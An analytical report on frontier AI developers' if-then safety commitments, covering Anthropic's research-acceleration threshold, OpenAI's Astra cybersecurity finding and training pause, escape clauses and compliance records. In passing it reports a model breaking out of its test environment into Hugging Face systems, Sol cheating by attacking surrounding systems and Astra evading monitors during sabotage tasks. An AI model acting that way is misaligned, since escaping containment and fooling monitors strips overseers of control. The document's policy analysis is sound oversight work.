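A company can also have a financial reason to report that a trigger has been met. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as a business plan built on AI that improves itself, with a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without such AI. An investor who believes in that plan would welcome news that AI has doubled the pace of research. So the November determination was not obviously against Anthropic's interests, and it doesn't show that the company would be equally frank about a finding that could only hurt it, such as that a model helps people make weapons.

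### Outside reviewers with full access

Reviewers with full access are the most direct remedy, and they appear to make a difference. METR found the miscounted survey answer in the February report and told the public that the August figure was close to 2, which nobody outside the company could have worked out. The internal evidence also surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

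Anthropic made its determination five days after METR's finding. The timing suggests a link, but outsiders have no way to find out whether the finding prompted the determination. Anthropic had already told investors on 2 November that it might imminently meet the threshold, and it may have reached its conclusion from the same data or after discussions with METR.

Reviewers have not yet had truly full access. Lorica points out that METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The terms of publication matter as much as access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, and Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review. Anthropic did not veto or redact anything, and the reviewers changed only minor points after its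 comments. Still, a reviewer who knows that the company can stop publication may soften a criticism before anyone asks. For its November documents, METR at least had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

The other weakness is speed. METR published its doubts about the 15 July models on 5 November, almost four months later. If the pace of progress really had doubled, that delay covered more than seven months of progress at the old pace. By then, Anthropic had released two more major models and made a decision about each. A review that arrives after the decision can correct the record but can't change what the company did. To influence the decision, the reviewer's estimate would have to reach the executives before they decide, by a deadline that both sides have agreed in advance.

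### Separating measurement from consequences

A developer can also reduce the pressure by making the consequences of the estimate milder, or by having different people make the estimate and decide what to do about it.

Milder consequences do seem to make it easier to admit that a threshold has been met. By the time Anthropic declared the threshold met in November, its policy separated the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Zinner quotes Anthropic as saying of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The declaration therefore obliged the company to do less than the recommendations would have required. But the evidence had also grown stronger since February, so nobody can say how much of Anthropic's candour was due to the milder consequences.

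But if a developer removes every consequence from a finding, it removes the pressure and also most of the reason for testing.

It is better to keep the consequence but have different people measure the trigger and decide the response, as drug trials do with their data monitoring committees. An AI developer could have a team estimate the speed-up in research and record the figure, its range and the method before anyone in charge of releases sees it. The executives would still decide what to do, and could disagree with the estimate, but they would have to do so openly rather than quietly change it. This would work better for triggers based on the pace of research than for those based on weapons, because the company already collects most of the data on research continuously. The measuring team should answer to the board or, at Anthropic, to the trust, because the separation would not help if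 the team reported to the same executives and depended on them for promotion.

### Publishing the reasoning

Publication helps because it lets others check an argument made by people with a stake in it. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of Anthropic's Risk Reports but changed position, writing in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August edition revealed a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that the company did not have to disclose. One example, highlighted by ai.rud.is, was an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers that Anthropic had failed to notice.

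The content of a developer's report matters more than its length. The August report ran to 186 pages but left out the most useful fact about this threshold, that the central estimate was just below 2. A verdict of "below the threshold" is useful only to someone who accepts the company's threshold and its standard of proof. A government that wanted to act at 1.5, or a researcher who preferred another baseline, could draw their own conclusions if they had the estimate and its range.

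Some evidence will remain too sensitive to publish immediately. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's full report, which would give elected officials the evidence without giving it to rival companies. A less confrontational option is to delay publication. Anthropic could deposit the forecasts behind its November determination with METR and release them after a year, when they would be of little use to a competitor. Readers could then compare the expected acceleration with what happened. Knowing this in advance would give the company a reason to be careful with forecasts that it now asks everyone to accept without seeing them.

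## What happens after a trigger is met

Once someone decides that a finding meets the trigger, the developer is obliged to respond as it promised. Some developers have promised a specific action, while others have promised little more than to reconsider.

### Kinds of response

The examples below are ordered by how much of the response is decided in advance, from most to least. The OpenAI examples come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The Anthropic examples come from *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis of the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026.

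| What the developer owes | Example | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| A named measure | At OpenAI's High level, staff must use multi-factor authentication to reach the model | Nothing directly, though an auditor could confirm it quickly |
| A required standard | At the High level, OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release | Whether they can get past the safeguards, but not how many successes would be too many |
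| A pause until there is a standard | At the Critical level, OpenAI halts further development until it has specified suitable safeguards | When the model comes out, but not whether training stopped |
| An argument that the risk is acceptable | Anthropic's former "affirmative case" for a model that could automate entry-level AI research | How good the argument is, if the company publishes it with the evidence |
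| A report | At its threshold for high-stakes sabotage, Anthropic describes the model's capabilities and its own monitoring | Whether the report came out, but not what it leaves out |
| Reconsideration | If a model gives real help towards a nuclear threat, OpenAI heightens safeguards and will "consider further actions" | Almost nothing about the considering, which leaves no public trace |

A strict response can be harder to check than a mild one. Anyone can see whether a developer has published a report, which is a mild response. A halt to training is about the most expensive response a developer can promise, but it happens inside data centres, where outsiders can't observe it.

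Committing to a specific safeguard in advance doesn't guarantee a good response either. A developer can install exactly the filter it promised two years ago and find that attackers now get round it easily. A promise to meet a standard avoids this problem, but someone has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI makes that decision itself. It publishes lists of possible safeguards, with ways to test each one, but describes them as illustrative and warns readers not to treat them as a checklist.

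Read literally, OpenAI's pause lasts until the company has *specified* safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, so the company could end the pause by writing the standard down. Another clause partly closes this loophole by requiring a model at the Critical level to have sufficient safeguards while it is still in development. But nobody outside the company can see when either condition is met.

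### OpenAI and Astra, August to September 2026

OpenAI was the first company to test an if-then commitment at its top level. On 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The next day it announced stricter controls on Astra, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection of the model's weights. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet those controls, and said that government agencies and safety organisations would help test the model.

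In a separate incident that summer, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face during testing.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The pause had lasted two weeks and covered the latest models OpenAI intended to release. The company's largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller runs went ahead so that staff could study the models' behaviour and test the safeguards. OpenAI also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

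The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Since it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did well on that test too, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led trials it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

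In the same announcement, OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. The safeguards had to protect against both malicious users and harmful actions the model might take without being asked.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more often to guard against malicious users. It refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers and other layers must catch the rest, about one request in twelve. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers at first.

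The company guarded against unauthorised actions with better training and with monitors that can stop the model partway through a task. It gave both models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left them a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests and Astra never did.

OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its visible reasoning, and that it sometimes succeeded in evading the company's monitors during sabotage tasks when testers told it to. OpenAI pointed out that the model did this under instruction and broke fewer safety rules overall. That is reassuring about Astra's usual behavior, but the monitors are there for when it behaves badly, and they were less reliable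 in those cases than before.

### What the framework required and what OpenAI did

The April 2025 framework seems to have been in force, because OpenAI defined the Critical level in almost exactly its words in both August and September.

| Clause in the April 2025 framework | What OpenAI did | Did it match? |
|---|---|---|
| Start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding | Tightened security and monitoring from 7 August, 25 days before the finding | Yes |
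| Halt further development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards | Paused the Astra work that fell short of the new controls, and continued other Astra work | Partly, if the clause applied at all |
| Have safeguards in place during development, whatever the plans for release | Added isolation, encryption and monitoring of Astra's use of tools | Yes, by OpenAI's account |
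| Update the framework before any model reaches the Critical level (an expectation, not a promise) | Announced a rewrite on 18 August, and still used the old definition on 1 September | No |
| Have the Safety Advisory Group judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, and company leaders decide | Announced that the safeguards were sufficient, without mentioning the group | Unclear |
| Publish the results, the reasons for release and information about the safeguards | Published several announcements and a system card | Yes |

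The halt, the framework's strictest response, is the hardest clause to assess because it was never clearly required. It applies to a model that has reached the Critical level, and in August OpenAI had concluded only that it couldn't rule this out. By the time OpenAI made the formal finding, it already had safeguards it considered sufficient, so it had no remaining reason to halt.

That may be a success, since a developer that starts early and has its safeguards ready when it makes the formal finding has done what Karnofsky hoped if-then commitments would encourage. But a developer that wanted to avoid a halt could produce the same sequence of events by putting off the finding until it was ready to release the model. The evidence doesn't show that OpenAI did this, and OpenAI reports running more evaluations in between. A deadline for turning "cannot rule out" into a yes or no would remove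 the doubt.

News coverage blurred the difference between slowing and halting development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The framework uses the word "halt" for a model that is Critical, but slowing down is a reasonable reading of the additional safeguards it requires for a model that might be.

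OpenAI had also not updated its framework, which has a long appendix on safeguards for the High level and nothing equivalent for the Critical level, so it had to work out what a Critical model needed while it was developing one. Its announcements describe the protections that Astra received but do not set a standard for the next model to meet. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said that a framework to codify this was still in progress.

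OpenAI did rather better on the substance of its framework than on the exact wording. It acted on inconclusive evidence, and spent more than it would have needed to if it had only wanted to look careful. The company estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, and says the security changes substantially delayed its research.

### The breach or the finding?

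The dates and OpenAI's own explanations cast doubt on whether the two-week pause proves that a capability threshold can stop a training run.

In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI says the pause followed the Hugging Face breach and was meant to harden the systems used for training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) likewise links the pause to a model's escape from its test environment. The 18 August announcement doesn't separate the effect of the breach from that of the Astra finding. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

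The breach was also an obvious cause of the wider use of monitoring. Constantin reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. After learning this, the company would have had reason to monitor more models even without a capability threshold.

One measure probably resulted from the finding. After the breach, OpenAI required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. On 7 August, after determining that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Only Astra got the extra monitoring, though the company and the breach were the same for the other models, so this is about as close to a controlled comparison as an outsider is likely to find.

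The finding seems to have led to tighter controls on one model, and the breach seems to have led to the pause that made headlines. The breach's role is less certain, since OpenAI might have paused because of Astra even without it.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic said on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model. Anyone who saw both announcements could easily conclude that Anthropic was carrying out its policy.

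The policy did not require a delay. Under the version that Anthropic replaced in February, if a model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic had also committed to pause if it could not put the required protections in place. The February version contains neither commitment, as Williams and Freund explain. Once a model meets the research threshold, Anthropic commits only to pursue the relevant nonbinding goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. A "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic reworded the threshold in July but kept this division between its own plans and its advice to everyone.

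A promise to pursue goals is a weak response to meeting a threshold, even if the goals are good. Anthropic was already supposed to be pursuing them, so an outsider would struggle to say what should change.

Amodei's announcement was much more concrete. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key paragraph. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable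 to safety projects.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the passage, in which the company adopts the wait "as an experiment", and finds the wait hopelessly inadequate. It is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the industry.

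Both measures look like new decisions. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls them voluntary and presents them as first steps towards principles that Amodei wants Congress to write into law. Its paragraph on the delay doesn't mention the threshold. In September, two months before Anthropic declared the threshold met, Amodei had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly.

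There is still some reason to connect the delay to the threshold. Both address the same danger. The delay is meant to improve security and alignment, and the Roadmap includes goals on both, so Anthropic could fairly count the delay as pursuing those goals. If the company had planned to start pretraining in November, it probably decided on the delay at about the time it was deciding whether it had met the threshold, and the same internal forecasts may have influenced both decisions.

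But Anthropic had not promised the six-week delay in its policy, even though the delay and the policy had a common cause. A reader could not have predicted the delay from the policy, and Anthropic could have started pretraining on schedule without breaking its word.

### How much the delay achieves

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, assessed the essay in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The group calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues for a pause in AI research as soon as possible. It thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than six weeks.

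The delay may also set back progress by less than six weeks, because the team can keep looking for better training methods while the run is on hold. Better methods could make up much of the lost time.

The waiting period applies to every new frontier model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long it would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They estimated that a 14-day wait would cause a delay of 37 days, and a 60-day wait a delay of 126 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous frontier model, which is only slightly worse.

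Anthropic said it was delaying pretraining to improve security and alignment before training a more powerful model. Six weeks could be very valuable if the company uses them to complete a protection that would otherwise have come too late. Outsiders can't easily judge whether it will, because Amodei gave a date for the run but no standard that the company must meet first. "At least six weeks" leaves room for a longer delay, but readers don't know what would cause one.

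### What the trigger adds to the response

A trigger causes a response if the developer would have responded differently or later without the finding. The earlier example of the developer with a possibly dangerous model shows how much this affects the test's value.

In that example the value of the test was 15.4q, where q is the follow-through probability. The calculation assumed that the developer would never add safeguards without a positive result. Now suppose there is some chance, r, that it adds them anyway, and that a negative result doesn't change this. Without the test, it saves an average of 10r per model compared with never adding safeguards. With the test, it saves 15.4q on flagged models but loses 5.4r by protecting models that passed, most of which are safe. The difference is

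Value of the test = 15.4q − 5.4r − 10r = 15.4(q − r)

A developer that responds to 90 percent of positive results, but would have responded 80 percent of the time anyway, gets only 1.5 from the test, while one that responds to half of them and would otherwise never respond gets 7.7. The first developer's record looks much better, but a researcher who wants a study to make a difference should take it to the second. A list of promised responses that happened would therefore overstate how much the findings mattered.

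Outsiders can roughly observe q, but r is about what would have happened otherwise. The best evidence about r would be a plan from before the finding. Under StanislavKrym's post, the commenter Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and was about to use its computing power for their later training anyway. An October schedule showing pretraining due to begin in November would resolve this, as would records of what the company's computers did in December. Without publishing either, Anthropic could show both to the outside evaluators who now work inside the company. Another commenter, Jacob Young, expects that an employee would speak up if the delay were a sham. That offers some protection, but employees may not know what the executives would have decided without the threshold.

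Changes in competition may also have caused the delay. A third commenter, Roger Dearnaley, suggests that Anthropic can slow down because Chinese companies are falling behind and OpenAI has had to slow down too. If so, the delay depended more on Anthropic's rivals than on its models. The next delay would help test this explanation, since a company that slows down only when it has a comfortable lead will not do so in a close race, even if the evidence of danger is stronger.

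What ends the response also helps show whether it was tied to safeguards. OpenAI restarted its large run after putting new security requirements in place, which suggests that those requirements were a real condition for restarting. A pause that ends on a planned date, regardless of the state of the safeguards, is harder to distinguish from an ordinary gap in the schedule.

Sometimes a pause has no single cause. If the breach alone would have led OpenAI to pause, and so would the Astra finding alone, then removing either one would not have prevented the pause. The threshold would still have mattered in a summer without a breach, but we can't establish that from the record of a summer when both occurred.

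Developers could make this much easier to judge with very little effort. When a company announces that a model has met a trigger, it could list what it is doing because of the finding, what it had already planned, and what would end each measure. OpenAI did the first of these for Astra's extra monitoring, in a single sentence with a date. OpenAI has also committed in its framework to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, so it should have the material for the rest. In January, Anthropic could publish the security and alignment standard that the new training run had to meet, and say whether it would have delayed the run longer if it had missed that standard.

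## What holds a developer to a voluntary promise

A developer that promises to pause if its model becomes dangerous gets most of the benefit early. Researchers who worry about safety may be more willing to join, and legislators may feel less need to step in. The developer has to pause only if someone later finds that the model is dangerous, and by then it already has the staff and the goodwill. A developer that made the promise sincerely in 2023 could therefore see it as a bad deal by 2026.

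### Why sincere promises fail

Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott illustrated it with a flood plain in a 1977 paper, *Rules Rather than Discretion*. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But once the houses are there, it makes sense for the government to protect them. People expect this, so they ignore the announcement and build.

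Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), explained how people can make a promise believable by ensuring that breaking it would hurt them more. He imagines a kidnapper who would like to free the victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim promises not to, but will have no reason to keep quiet once free. One solution is for the victim to confess to something that would be ruinous if it came out. The victim is better off for confessing, because the kidnapper could reveal the secret if the promise were broken and so has a reason to believe it.

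Let C be the cost to a developer of carrying out the response and R the cost of breaking the promise. A developer that considers only its own interests will respond if C is less than R. In the earlier example, the safeguards cost 10 and the long delay costs 80. If breaking a promise costs 30, the developer adds the safeguards but refuses the delay. So the probability that a developer follows through varies between its promises, and falls as the cost of the response rises.

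Another weakness of a safety framework is that the developer can amend it. If an amendment would take only a few meetings and draw some critical articles, the developer may drop any safeguard that is more burdensome than that, however disgraceful an open breach would be. This is presumably why METR asked in 2023 for assurance that policy changes would not be rushed or opaque.

### Who would notice a broken promise

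Every public promise relies on the embarrassment of breaking it. Anthropic's Roadmap goals are nonbinding, but Williams and Freund report that the company accepts that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the RSP, has said that most of the old policy's force inside Anthropic came from everyone knowing that the leadership had publicly declared a goal. Anyone who endangered the goal met resistance from colleagues.

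But breaking a promise embarrasses a developer only if other people can tell, and very few could tell that testers had made a half-hearted attempt to bring out a model's abilities. The promise must also be clearly worded, because a company can hardly be embarrassed for failing to "consider further actions".

Employees are better placed to notice a breach, and they can make it damaging by resigning or talking to journalists. Schelling observed that union leaders sometimes stir up their members before a wage negotiation so that the leaders couldn't settle for much less than they demanded, even if they wanted to. A developer does something similar when it recruits people by telling them how seriously it takes safety. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff in September about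 coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. This followed resignations and public warnings from former researchers, but it also followed the disclosure of the security breaches, so staff pressure was not the only cause.

Anthropic and OpenAI both give employees ways to find and report violations. In March 2026, Anthropic published an expanded reporting policy that lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation. Anthropic also has an anonymous reporting channel and shares unredacted Risk Reports with staff who hold its regular clearance. At OpenAI, any employee can raise a concern about the Preparedness Framework and ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

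A summary is most useful to readers who know what it should contain. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. If the report is right, the company lost a group that would have been among the first to recognise a breach.

Employees may also forgive a developer for the most important breach, refusing to pause alone. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and elsewhere signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), it urges the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development, and acknowledges that no single company is in a position to slow down alone. Someone who signed it would find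 it awkward to resign over their employer's refusal to pause alone.

A board can punish executives for a breach, since in most companies it can dismiss them. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision made under the framework. The Safety Advisory Group has no such power, because the company's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and can decide without it. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report if the company justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to the risk rivals already impose. This is a stronger check than a general duty of oversight, because the executives must give the directors their argument in writing.

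Anthropic also has an outside party check once a year whether it has followed its main procedural commitments. The reviewer could discover a skipped evaluation that nobody else outside the company would hear about, and a bad review would be hard to dismiss as a critic's complaint. But a company can release several major models between annual reviews, and it can follow every procedure and still misjudge the evidence.

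Customers put little pressure on a developer to keep its promise, and may even press it to loosen its safeguards. They notice price, speed and refusals. Karnofsky has described customers complaining when Anthropic's classifiers block harmless requests, and asking for exemptions. A bank that builds on a model would care about a theft of its data, but it would learn of a neglected safeguard only after something had gone wrong.

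Investors would care about a scandal, and a company that misleads them about its safety practices can face legal penalties. They would probably care more about a long pause, since roughly 40 percent of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios. Investors therefore give a developer some reason to keep a promise to adopt a cheap safeguard, but a much stronger reason to break a promise to pause for a long time.

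### The problem of pausing alone

Suppose a careful developer and a less careful rival can each pause or continue, and a pause is long enough to change who is ahead. In each cell below, the first number is how good the outcome is for the careful developer, and the second is how good it is for the rival.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful developer pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
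| **Careful developer continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both developers would rather pause together than race. But the careful developer does better by continuing, whatever the rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival continues. The rival faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both continue and get 1 each.

Suppose that breaking a promise to pause lowers a developer's payoff by 2. A developer that has promised will then pause whatever its rival does. If both have promised, both pause and get 3. If only the careful developer has promised, it gets 0 and the less careful one takes the lead. Strengthening one company's promise can therefore leave that company worse off, and perhaps everyone else too, if its rival has poorer safeguards.

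The table exaggerates how much a developer loses from a short pause. OpenAI paused for two weeks and Anthropic delayed for six without waiting for rivals to agree, so companies can evidently accept losing a few weeks. The table describes a pause of many months or years, which the most demanding responses might require.

The table may also overstate how much the rival wants a joint pause. Karnofsky doesn't think the race is a prisoner's dilemma at all, because some companies not far behind the leaders would welcome a competitor's pause as an opportunity. That is true in any prisoner's dilemma, but the race isn't one if such a company would rather race than pause together. If its payoff from a joint pause were 0.5 instead of 3, it wouldn't want to agree to one.

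OpenAI's leaders talk as though agreement is possible. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI has promised to work on such standards with other developers "with or without government support", and published a first proposal in *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. If each company pauses only on condition that the others do, a company that continues no longer has a chance of getting the payoff of 4, and pausing becomes the better choice. But each company must be able to check that the others have paused, and a halt in training is hard to observe.

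### Escape clauses

Developers have tried to deal with competitive pressure by writing an escape clause into their promises. The clause usually lets them relax a commitment when a rival goes ahead without safeguards.

| Version | What has to happen | What limits the developer |
|---|---|---|
| METR's suggestion, September 2023 | Other developers' continued scaling poses an unacceptably high risk, and the developer has exhausted other ways of preventing it | It must tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe, and keep working for limits on everyone |
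| Anthropic's first RSP, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness is likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe | In that example, AI must itself be useful in the defence |
| Anthropic's second version, October 2024 | Another developer passes one of Anthropic's thresholds, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government |
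| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must confirm this rigorously, judge that relaxing would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, say publicly that it is relaxing, and stay more protective than the other developer |

The first version of Anthropic's promise let the company set it aside only in the face of something like a rogue state on the brink of disaster, while the second required only an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards. Williams and Freund, who quote both versions, point out that the later clause was in a footnote and made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. Many readers still took the promise to pause as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

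Under METR's wording, a company that used the exit clause would have to announce that AI systems, including its own, posed an immediate danger of catastrophe. Few executives would want to tell their customers that, so a developer would probably not use the clause just because a safeguard had become inconvenient.

OpenAI limited how far it can relax its safeguards in response to a rival's high-risk system. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions only a rival that "releases" such a system, though the framework itself also covers one that has only developed it. OpenAI must remain more protective than the rival, a requirement meant to prevent a race to the bottom. But this requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards. Several developers with the same clause could also weaken their safeguards in turn, each staying only slightly more protective than the rival it is responding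 to.

The condition about overall risk has a similar gap. If ten companies relax their safeguards, each may be able to argue honestly that it adds little risk, even though together they add a great deal. Williams and Freund worry that an escape clause gives a company a reason to argue that its models add little risk even when they add a lot.

### Whether an escape clause empties the promise

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism when it appeared. The basic objection to such clauses is that they release a developer from its promise when competition is fierce and others are being careless, which is when outsiders most need the developer to keep it.

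The objection gets stronger as the number of rivals grows. Suppose each rival has an independent 20 percent chance of activating the clause before the developer's own model meets the trigger. The promise then has a 64 percent chance of still holding with two rivals, 33 percent with five, and 11 percent with ten. In his 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky hoped that nobody would need an escape clause soon, because a few developers interested in if-then commitments would probably build the next generation of the most capable models. He also expected any given capability to get cheaper to produce and bring in more companies. If he is right, a clause that any one of them can activate will become easier to use every year.

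Defenders of escape clauses reply that nobody would believe a promise without one. Suppose a developer would lose 80 by pausing if its rivals continue, but only 20 if they take similar precautions, and would lose 30 by breaking its word. If its rivals continued, it would break an unconditional promise to pause, and anyone who knew the figures could predict this. With an escape clause for that case, the developer promises only what it would really do. It also avoids a public breach that would make its other promises less believable.

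This is a good argument for attaching an escape clause to a long pause, but a poor one for attaching it to every safeguard. A developer loses less by keeping a filter that costs 10 than by breaking a promise, whatever its competitors do, so people could believe an unconditional promise to keep the filter. OpenAI's clause doesn't distinguish between a long pause and other safeguards, but Anthropic's current policy does. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026 but commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections regardless of what competitors do. It has also added something like an escape clause in reverse, under which it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and can match them at a similar cost.

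To apply either kind of clause, a developer needs to know what its rivals are doing. It can test a competitor's released model, but it can't inspect the competitor's security or unreleased models. An independent comparison of several companies' safeguards could show each company whether the condition for relaxing or catching up has been met, and so affect its decision.

### The record so far

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the most systematic check of whether AI companies keep voluntary promises. It covers eight commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Jennifer Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and searched for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately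 scored each company on each indicator, agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, while the other ten averaged about 40.

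Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. The lower figure looks right, because no company scored above two-thirds, and even if the other five had all scored that high, the average would be only 21 percent.

These scores measure disclosure. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish any. A company with excellent security could score zero if it published nothing about it. Scores can also be too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many of them don't make models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a step towards meeting a commitment even when the company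 did something contradictory elsewhere.

All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps them advertise. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, showed that they shared non-public information with the government. This fits the idea that companies keep promises that require little sacrifice, though evidence of sharing information with the government might also be harder to find.

None of this directly tests an if-then commitment, because the White House promises were mostly unconditional. Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under the RSP comes closer. The company reported four shortfalls:

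- It finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tasks in its test of autonomy without amending the policy, which one reading of an ambiguous passage required.
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one area, the evaluations were not designed to establish the promised safety buffer.

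Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The third is the most serious, because it could make a dangerous model look safe, and the company responded by tracking such gaps. It dealt with the other three at least partly by changing the policy, for instance by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It had a reason to do so, since rushed tests are worse. But the change also shows that the company could easily amend its promise instead of keeping it, even when keeping it meant finishing three days sooner.

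Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing a three-day delay that outsiders would probably never have noticed. But a company's review of itself can't reveal what the company missed or preferred to leave out. The newer outside reviews mostly don't audit whether the company kept each of its promises. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, for example, assessed whether the company's arguments supported its conclusions about risk.

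The record is also weak evidence about demanding promises, because developers have kept so few of them. If a company kept 20 out of 20 easy promises, that would be good evidence that it keeps at least 86 percent of promises that are about as easy, but almost no evidence about whether it would stop training for a year. In the earlier model, a kept promise shows only that breaking it would have hurt the company more than keeping it did.

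Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a promise, what they did about it and whether they would have done the same anyway. The report would be even more useful if it included how much money and computing power each measure took and how much delay it caused. Outsiders could then see how much a company has given up to keep a promise, and judge how far that is from the pause it might one day be obliged to make.

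## Changing a commitment after it has been made

A developer can escape a burdensome promise without breaking it by rewriting it before it comes due. It may also have good reasons to rewrite it. Anyone who drafted a safety framework in 2023 had to guess what models could do three years later and which safeguards would work, and some of those guesses were bound to be wrong. The developer has to keep acting on its mistakes if the promise can never change, but if it can change the promise at will, a researcher who plans a study around it can't tell what the result will lead to.

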